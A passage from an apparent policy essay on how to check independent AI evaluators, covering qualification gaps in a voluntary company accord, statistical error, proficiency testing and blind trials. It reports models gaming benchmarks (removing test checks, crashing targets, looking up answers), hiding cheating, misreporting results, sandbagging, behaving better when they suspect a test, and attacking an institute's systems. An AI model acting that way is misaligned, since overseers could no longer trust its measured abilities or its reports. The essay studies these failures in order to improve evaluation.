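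The third layer is an accord in which six leading AI companies promise to bring in private evaluators, which nobody has the job of approving. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complained that the accord does not define who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that required them, so Desai is not a neutral witness. But the complaint is easy to check against the two-page accord, and neither Mascellino's account of it nor *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions any qualifications.

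The omission matters more because the outsider's job, assessing whether a company's controls work, is so loosely defined. One developer might hire an audit firm to read the policies, interview staff and confirm that the monitoring team meets every week. Another might hire a technical evaluator to try to slip a dangerous request past the monitors. Both could say they had kept their promise, but the second would have learned far more about whether its monitors catch such requests, while the first might have learned more about whether anyone acts on the alarms.

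Desai makes much the same point about skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine governance and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of their work, but warns against making the process too expensive for smaller developers. Desai, who heads an accredited firm, suggests accreditation only as a further safeguard "where appropriate".

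No law backs the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Rugaber and colleagues report that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The signatories left open the possibility that Congress or regulators would later turn the four steps into binding rules.

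Until then, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If they use those meetings to decide who qualifies as an independent evaluator, they will be setting the requirements for the people who check their work. The US institute could offer an alternative without new powers, because its mandate already covers voluntary standards and agreements with evaluators. It could, for instance, publish a short list of minimum qualifications and invite the six companies to hire only firms that meet them. A company that ignored the list would face no penalty, but it would have to explain its choice to its board, and perhaps to its insurers.

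## How can the method of a single evaluation be checked?

Someone has to review a particular test to find out whether it works, even if the evaluator meets a list of minimum qualifications. A reviewer of Larkfield's hacking challenges would ask for the tasks, the scoring code, the settings and a record of every run, and look for errors in each. Both institutes have published good examples of such errors, many of which they found in their own tests.

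### Whether the tasks support the claim

The reviewer should first write down the claim that the score is meant to support, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Larkfield's 12 flags out of 100 are direct evidence that the model can solve some capture-the-flag challenges. They are weaker evidence about whether it could attack a real company, where there is no planted flag to find, and weaker still about what a novice could do with its help, because no novice took part.

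Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. In an example from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a model that does well on an "intelligence" benchmark is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark has high construct validity. If the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The paper reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and offers a checklist for building new benchmarks, but it describes concrete best practices as difficult to identify. A reviewer can therefore use the checklist to find gaps in a test, but has no agreed pass mark.

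At a minimum, Larkfield should explain in writing how its tasks support its claim, listing the steps an attacker has to complete and identifying those the challenges leave out. Outside experts could then judge whether the list is realistic. A result from outside the test, such as the trial with novices, would be stronger evidence because it could prove Larkfield's argument wrong.

The UK institute limited its own claims in this way when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Some of the tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. The institute therefore warned that the model might not be able to attack a well-defended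 system. It also concluded that ranges without defences would stop being enough to tell the most capable models apart. The reviewer should look for similar gaps in Larkfield's challenges and check that its report mentions them.

### How hard the evaluator tried

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is a dangerous direction for a safety test to be wrong in.

The most useful evidence comes from repeating the evaluation with more computing power each time. Larkfield could set a limit of 1 million tokens per challenge, then 10 million, then 100 million. (A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes.) If the score levels off, more computing power alone probably won't raise it much, although better tools or prompts still might. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, Larkfield has only found a lower bound on what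 the model can do.

The UK institute got the second result with Mythos Preview. The model's performance was still improving when the institute had raised the budget to 100 million tokens, so the institute had a valid score for that budget but did not know the most the model could do. If Larkfield had stopped at 1 million tokens and reported the score as "the model's ability", the reviewer should accept the score but not that description of it.

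The reviewer also needs to know what access the developer gave. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release, and could see the model's written reasoning. To assess how well the model could do AI research, METR ran only a small number of its own evaluations. It relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

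METR called this assessment preliminary and listed its sources, which lets a reader separate what METR measured from what Anthropic told it. METR probably had little time in ten days to try different prompts and tools on long tasks, so a poor score on one of its own tests would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### Whether the score is right

A scoring program can only check something measurable, such as whether code passes its tests, and a model may pass that check without doing the task.

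Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US institute in late 2025, count this as cheating because the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. Their definition concerns the damage to the measurement, so it does not require an intent to deceive.

The institute, then called CAISI, looked for cheating in its logs from earlier evaluations. One set came from its private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to attack a server through a specified software flaw. A scoring program checks the server for a particular effect, such as a crash. In one run that CAISI describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, instead of using the flaw, and the program recorded a success. Several other models found ways around the same tasks.

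The institute also examined SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special logic to satisfy the tests.

A reviewer can look for such loopholes by trying to score points without solving anything, for instance by submitting an empty answer or crashing the target and seeing what the program records. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley did this on a larger scale and reached near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task, according to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*. This shows that the loopholes exist, but not how often models use them without being asked. To find that out, an evaluator has to look at real runs, as the US institute did.

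### Whether the model already had the answers

A test may have leaked into a model's training data, or the model may find the answers while taking the test. These two problems need different checks.

Canary strings and secret questions help keep test questions out of a model's training data. A reviewer can also compare the model's scores on older tasks with its scores on similar tasks written after its training ended. If the new tasks are no harder, much lower scores on them would suggest that the model had memorised some of the older ones.

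But new questions do not prevent a model from looking things up. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post their solutions online. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in three runs by finding a flag or a solution on the web, and o3 did so in one. Models can also find answers without internet access. The institute once accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and models found it.

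Hamin and Edelman give these rates for successful cheating:

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for flags and solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code, with the fault already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

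These figures are lower bounds, because the institute may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models. The 0.2% for getting past the SWE-bench tests comes entirely from o4-mini, which did so on 1% of its tasks.

Most of the rates are too low to change a verdict, but the CVE-Bench rate could change one. It would add about five false successes on a test of 100 tasks. If a client regarded a score of 40% as dangerous, a model that solved 36 tasks legitimately would score about 41% and appear dangerous.

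Cutting off the internet would prevent most of the lookups, but it can also make a test less realistic, because real attackers and programmers go online. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI runs coding tests entirely offline, but in hacking tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. A reviewer should ask Larkfield what its rule on internet access is, whether the prompt states it clearly and whether anything enforces it.

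### Statistical error

Even a well-designed test gives a somewhat different score each time it is run. Suppose Larkfield tests another model, which solves 30 of the 100 challenges. Larkfield's client treats a true success rate of 40% or more as dangerous, so the reviewer has to decide whether a score of 30% is far enough below 40% to be reassuring.

The standard error (SE) is the usual measure of how much a score varies by chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the formula is:

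SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is 0.30 and *n* is 100, so the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/100), or about 0.046. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 percentage points, either side of the score, so it runs from about 21% to 39%. If Larkfield kept drawing new sets of 100 similar tasks and calculating an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The whole interval is below 40%, so Larkfield reports that the model is under the threshold.

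But the formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. Larkfield may have written five challenges about each of 20 vulnerable programs. A model will then tend to solve or fail all five challenges about a program, depending on whether it understands that program. The 100 tasks therefore contain much less information than 100 unrelated ones.

For groups of *m* tasks with a correlation of *r* within each group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five tasks per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √3, from 0.046 to about 0.079. Larkfield's 100 tasks therefore give only as much precision as about 33 independent tasks.

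| | 100 independent tasks | 20 groups of five related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% | 30% |
| Standard error | 4.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 95% interval | 21% to 39% | 14% to 46% |
| Is the true rate below 40%? | Probably, but only just | The test cannot settle it |

The score is the same in both columns, but the verdict is different. Whether the model passes depends on who has the burden of proof. If the client's rule treats a model as dangerous unless a test shows otherwise, the model fails on the second analysis. If the rule treats a model as safe unless a test shows that it is dangerous, the model passes on both. A reviewer should check that Larkfield chose its rule before it saw the score.

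Writing more challenges about the same 20 programs would hardly narrow the interval. With ten per program, or 200 in all, it would still run from about 15% to 45%. Adding more programs would help more. If the score stayed at 30%, Larkfield would need about 245 challenges on 49 programs to bring the top of the interval just below 40%. If all the challenges were independent, it would need only 81.

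Real evaluations can be much smaller than this. In May 2026 the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The simple formula is unreliable for samples this small. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives intervals of about 31% to 83% for the first range and 11% to 60% for the second. These intervals overlap so much that a reader couldn't be confident that the second range was harder for the model.

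That may not matter, because the institute's most important finding was that the model could complete the second range, which no model had done before. One genuine success is enough to show that it can. Estimating how often it would succeed would take many more attempts, and drawing conclusions about other networks would take more ranges.

To check the statistics, a reviewer needs the result of every attempt, labelled by group of related tasks, not just the overall score. Statistical intervals don't account for the other errors in this section. If the model would have solved 55 challenges with better prompts, running more challenges with the same poor prompts would only make Larkfield more confident in a score that is too low.

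### What the transcripts show

A transcript records, step by step, what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. GPT-5's lookup on Cybench was scored as an ordinary success, but the transcript shows that the model downloaded a published solution, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found.

Transcripts also reveal faults that make a model look worse. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the UK institute's own automated safety tests, which found problems including refusals and faulty tools. If a model refuses a task, or the tool it needs is broken, the scoring program records a failure even though the model may be able to do the task.

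Some of these transcripts were dozens of pages long, so nobody could read them all. The US institute used AI models to search its logs and asked people to check what the models found. It started with deliberately broad instructions, such as to report every internet search, then refined them to reduce false alarms. Several AI reviewers judged each transcript independently. They became more reliable when the institute told them the intended solution, because finding a hidden flag can look like a shortcut to a reviewer who doesn't know where the task's author put it.

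The search also found many failed attempts. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench challenges, but none guessed correctly. Such attempts do not affect the score, but evaluators can learn from them which loopholes to close before they test a more capable model.

The UK institute has since found the same tendency in newer models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor reviewed transcripts from the institute's hacking tests and found that every model in the analysis had tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. In one case, a mistake in the institute's setup had made a task impossible. A model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert.

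A reviewer has to look at a model's actions as well as its explanations. Asking the model whether it cheated would take much less effort, but models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Skimming the transcripts may not be enough to check a grader's verdict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI grader flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the transcripts, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to matter.

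The UK institute reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of them includes a successful cheat. An outsider can't confirm this without the transcripts. A reviewer of Larkfield should ask to see at least a sample of the firm's transcripts and find out how many a person has read. If the firm uses an AI monitor, the reviewer could add some known cases of cheating to the transcripts it checks and count how many it catches.

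This check may get harder. Drawing on the UK institute's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, in some cases faster than the researchers expected. Evaluators also do not always have full access to a model's reasoning. The UK institute lacked it for two of the OpenAI models in its cheating analysis, and a private firm with less influence might get less access.

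### Whether someone else can repeat the run

If a second team uses the same tasks, model and settings, it should get the same score, allowing for chance. Repeating the evaluation like this is a good way to catch clerical mistakes and undisclosed choices. It checks less than a comparison between laboratories that each use their own approach, and it will not reveal an error in the test itself.

Different settings can turn the same benchmark into quite different tests. While looking for cheating, the US institute noticed that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had been running it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether models should have access. Two firms could therefore have published scores on the same 498 tasks when only one had given its model internet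 access.

The exact version of the model matters too. The original Mythos Preview did not complete the UK institute's second range, but a version that came out about a month later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If a report gave only the model's name, a second team that got a different result could not tell whether the first team had made a mistake or had tested an older version.

Published records also let outsiders check old results. People discovered that models taking SWE-bench Verified could find later fixes in the history of the code they were working on. The benchmark's website holds the logs behind its leaderboard, so people could check which earlier scores this had affected.

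For tests that have to stay secret, CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset of the tasks and keeping the rest private. An evaluator that can't share any transcripts can still describe its settings and how it looked for cheating. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could also rerun a random selection of the private tasks.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The model may mention this in its output or written reasoning, or the only signs may be internal ones that researchers need special tools to detect. Awareness is the biggest problem for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A model might behave well because it suspects a test but behave differently in real use.

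AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests covered only a limited range of bad behaviour.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal workings for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

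If the measure is sound, a methods reviewer can conclude that the model suspected a test in many of the audits. Any good behavior in those audits is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the other 57% of transcripts, because the measure leaves out cases where nothing connected the suspicion to a choice the model made.

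But the reviewer can't conclude from this figure that the model behaved well *because* it suspected a test, or that it will misbehave after release. The figure doesn't even establish that the model is good at recognising tests. If the model also showed such signs in 40% of its real conversations, they would hardly distinguish tests from real use, whereas a rate of only 5% would make them very informative. The reviewer therefore needs the rate in real conversations as well as the rate in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models sabotage safety research, separately measures how inclined models are to distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it.

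Anthropic's own measure examines a model's internal workings for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are compatible with the UK institute's 96%, which comes from a different test, because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

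An evaluator can measure this by changing how strongly the model suspects a test and comparing its behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier* summarises an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. When they removed awareness of being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added awareness, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that suspicion can make a model look better behaved than it is.

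The effect varies greatly between models. In the LessWrong experiment, peralice added one line to the top of a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, the author chose the wording that seemed most revealing, so other wordings might have less effect.

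Bad behaviour is still informative when the model suspects a test. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside one of the UK institute's hacking tests by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

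Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem. If a model finds a flag by the intended route, it has the skill, even if it suspected it was being tested. A failure is more ambiguous, because a model that suspects a test might hold back.

For a test of behaviour, a reviewer could ask Larkfield to run each scenario with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and to report both results. If the two results are similar, awareness of that sign probably has little effect on the model's behaviour. Larkfield should also include some ordinary tasks, because a model may respond differently to an obvious trap. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of its runs in most of the environments that peralice's team had designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring.

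## How can evaluators be tested against known answers and against each other?

Larkfield may get the wrong answer even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with its methods. Scientists in other fields guard against this by having a laboratory measure something whose value someone else already knows.

### How other laboratories prove themselves

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. To meet it, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to monitor whether its results are valid. It can measure a reference material, such as a bottle of water with a certified lead content, and see whether it gets the certified figure. It can also measure the same sample again on another day, or with different staff, to see how much the result varies.

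Staff who know the certified figure may keep adjusting the instrument until they reach it. A proficiency test avoids this problem. The provider sends samples to many laboratories at once. LGC AXIO, which sells such tests, says in its *2026 Catalogue* (2026) that the laboratories do not know the expected values, and that the provider uses the statistical methods in the standard ISO 13528 to decide which results are acceptable. A laboratory can also track its results over several years and discover, for instance, that it always measures a little low.

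Accreditors use ISO/IEC 17043 to assess organisations that run proficiency tests, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023) explains. A government institute that ran such tests for AI evaluators could therefore have its own competence assessed.

Proficiency testing takes effort even in mature fields. ISOBudgets' *Proficiency Testing and Interlaboratory Comparisons*, a consultant's guide, describes it as a problem for many accredited laboratories.

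### What would play each part for AI

| In a water laboratory | For an AI evaluator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | A frozen model with a known score | The score depends on how the evaluator runs the model |
| Proficiency test | The same model and secret tasks, sent to several evaluators | The tasks may leak |
| Blind sample | A model with a planted ability or fault | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |
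| Repeat measurement | The same tasks, run again | Models give varying answers |

The reference model would probably need to be one that anyone can download, because an institute can keep an exact copy for years, whereas a developer may change or withdraw a commercial model. But an exact copy does not guarantee the same score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that the international network of institutes completed in July, warns that companies hosting the same model can deliver materially different capabilities. For example, one company may have compressed the model to save memory or limited how much text it can read. Answers vary even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting supposed to remove randomness.

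The network advises evaluators to run a few questions first, compare their results with published scores and investigate any large gap. This is an informal use of a reference material, and it should catch a broken set-up. It is less useful for testing the evaluators themselves, since an evaluator that recognises the model can look up the expected score.

Secret tasks would solve that problem. NIST already keeps some to grade models in its AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and that NIST will accept very few outside models at first. To grade evaluators instead, NIST could measure a frozen model on secret tasks, then give several firms the model and the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

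This arrangement would show whether Larkfield can run someone else's test, but not whether its own 100 challenges are any good. If Larkfield used its own challenges, the difference between its score and NIST's would be meaningless, because the scores would be percentages of different sets of challenges.

A model with a planted ability avoids this difficulty. Researchers can train a model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. They test the model with the password to learn what it can do, then give it to the evaluator without the password. Larkfield could investigate with any tasks and tools it chose, and would have to report whether the model had a hidden ability. The correct answer would not depend on the institute's skill at elicitation.

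### Scoring a result

Suppose the US institute has a frozen model that solves 42% of a set of secret hacking tasks, give or take 6 percentage points. Larkfield runs the same tasks and reports 36%, give or take 5. Laboratories commonly score such a comparison with the *E*n number:

*E*n = (evaluator's result − reference value) / √(U_evaluator² + U_reference²)

U is the uncertainty each side states, usually at 95% confidence. A score between −1 and 1 passes. Larkfield's score is −6/√(5² + 6²), or −0.77, so its result agrees with the reference within the stated uncertainties.

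| Larkfield's result | *E*n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 36 ± 5 | −0.77 | Pass |
| 25 ± 5 | −2.18 | Fail |
| 25 ± 10 | −1.46 | Fail |
| 25 ± 20 | −0.81 | Pass |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Larkfield can pass with a result of 25% by stating an uncertainty of 16 points or more. Stating such a wide uncertainty need not be cheating, because an honest firm would report roughly 25 ± 20 after only 18 independent tasks. But a client can do very little with an estimate that a model's success rate is somewhere between 5% and 45%.

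A scheme must therefore limit the uncertainty as well as the score, and that second limit largely determines what the test costs. Larkfield would need about 70 independent tasks to report a score of 25 ± 10, and about 350 to report 36 ± 5. The institute's reference score must be precise too. If it were only as precise as 42 ± 20, Larkfield would pass with 25 ± 5.

A single pass is also weak evidence that a firm is unbiased. A firm that scored −0.8 in five consecutive rounds would pass every time but would almost certainly be underestimating what models can do. A scheme for safety tests might therefore reasonably be stricter about low results than high ones.

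### What governments have compared so far

The UK and US institutes jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They pooled their findings about each model but largely ran separate tests, so these exercises were not designed to show whether two laboratories would get the same answer.

The international network has come closer to that in three joint exercises.

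| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Public benchmarks in maths, reading and multilingual knowledge | The US, the UK and Singapore |
| February 2025, on safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Prompts about five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore, with independent runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025, on fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea |
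| July 2025, on hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 challenges from two benchmarks | The UK, the EU and Australia |

The 2024 pilot is the most instructive for anyone designing a proficiency test, because three institutes measured the same model on the same benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
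|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading, with some unanswerable questions) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first score on GSM8K was 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Any of the three institutes, working alone, might have published its first figure in good faith.

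Judging by the number of questions in each benchmark, the published ± figures look like single standard errors, so they need doubling to give a 95% uncertainty. The UK's GSM8K score then has an *E*n of about −1.0 against the US score, which is right at the limit for satisfactory agreement. Singapore published no uncertainty, so its *E*n can't be calculated without guessing that figure.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 is much larger. The UK's *E*n against the US is about −9, which would be a very bad result for a water laboratory. The gap came mainly from the prompts, and neither institute had made a mistake. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the UK and Singapore used basic instructions. The stated uncertainties cover chance variation but not the choice of prompt, which had a far larger effect here.

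In a proficiency test for AI evaluators, the institute could fix the prompts, which would make the scores comparable but test little beyond careful execution. Or it could let the evaluators choose their own prompts and tell them to find the most the model can do, in which case a low score would be a failure of elicitation. The second design is harder to run but closer to what people hire dangerous-capability evaluators to do.

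The two later exercises show how difficult it can be to establish the right answer. In February 2025 the institutes tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and that an AI judge and human annotators graded the replies separately. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the warning.

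The human annotators weren't a perfect reference either, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese replies according to Canadian law, found that a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer worked, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An evaluator in another country could correctly have given the opposite grade.

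Disagreement was greater in July 2025, when the institutes tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Sometimes the judges and annotators disagreed about whether the task was malicious. In other cases an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which humans counted as a failure and some AI judges counted as a pass. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and they warned that a difference of 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

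The hacking part of the exercise had clearer answers, since each challenge had a flag to find, but some of the tasks were faulty. Keyword searches of the transcripts for one benchmark found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that more capable models would probably have got around many of these faults. An institute would have to find such errors before using the tasks to assess evaluators, or it would mark evaluators down for faults in its own tests.

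These exercises were not meant to grade the participants, and most could not have been graded meaningfully. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each institute's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but the lead institute ran them. When one laboratory produces all the outputs and the others annotate them, comparing the annotations can show whether the annotators agree, but not whether they could have produced the outputs themselves. Adan and colleagues want participants to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work, which would also make the exercises much more like proficiency tests.

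The US did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), have since jointly evaluated how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use.

### Blind trials with planted faults

In December 2025 the UK institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a blind trial of whether investigators can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless they received a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other models did not sandbag, but the team could give any model odd habits, such as using too many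 double negatives, to make it look suspicious.

A second team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

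Training was nevertheless the best method the team had. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This is a problem for an evaluator who has to say whether a model was sandbagging, though it may not matter to one who only wants to know the most the model can do.

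Taylor and colleagues caution that the password models may be easier to unlock than a model that started sandbagging on its own. In other respects, the password models may be harder to catch than a real case, because the first team trained them to fool investigators. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because the study had ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of investigators.

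Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released many more test items in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. In their experiments, an AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which sends the model many varied passages of text to complete, the figure rose to 58.0%.

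Results varied widely around those averages. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour connected with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Results also varied with the training method. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped little or not at all on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An examiner could therefore make almost any evaluator look good or bad by choosing which faults to plant. A fair scheme would have to give every evaluator faults of similar difficulty and publish how it had planted them, at least after the round was over.

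The number of planted faults matters too. Suppose Larkfield finds five out of five. If its true detection rate is *p* and the faults are independent, it will find all five with probability *p*⁵, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.55. The perfect score therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only true rates below about 55%, so Larkfield could still be missing four faults in every ten.

| Planted faults, all found | True detection rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
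|---|---|
| 5 | Below 55% |
| 10 | Below 74% |
| 20 | Below 86% |
| 29 | Below 90% |
| 59 | Below 95% |

To rule out a detection rate below 90%, Larkfield would have to find all of 29 faults, or 45 of 46 if it missed one.

The trial also needs models with no planted fault, because a firm could catch every faulty model by calling all of them faulty. The investigators in the sandbagging trial came close to doing this when they called four of the five models faulty. *AuditBench* cannot measure false alarms on fault-free models, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Its allowance of ten guesses is also generous, since a client who received ten different diagnoses of a model, one of them possibly correct, would not learn much.

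The sandbagging investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, a trial with 29 faulty models and 29 without faults would take almost 2,800 hours for each evaluator, roughly a year and a half of one person's work. An institute could spread the models over several years, as proficiency-test providers spread their rounds, but the evaluator's staff and tools might change in that time. A more realistic trial would probably use fewer models and publish the result with its wide uncertainty.

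### Private evaluators

No government institute appears to have published a test of this kind for a private evaluator, not even for Scale AI. Only government institutes and offices took part in the three joint exercises. FAR.AI helped produce the sandbagging trial, but that trial compared techniques for detecting sandbagging and did not grade any organisation.

The network wrote its July 2026 guidance for private evaluators, and the AI Security Institute says the network's members will next agree on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. Neither document proposes checking whether evaluators who read the guidance can get the right answer.

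Evaluators can already test themselves on the models with planted faults that both groups of researchers have released. An institute that wanted to test evaluators would have to train new models, because anyone can look up the faults in the released ones.

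## What could a certificate truthfully say?

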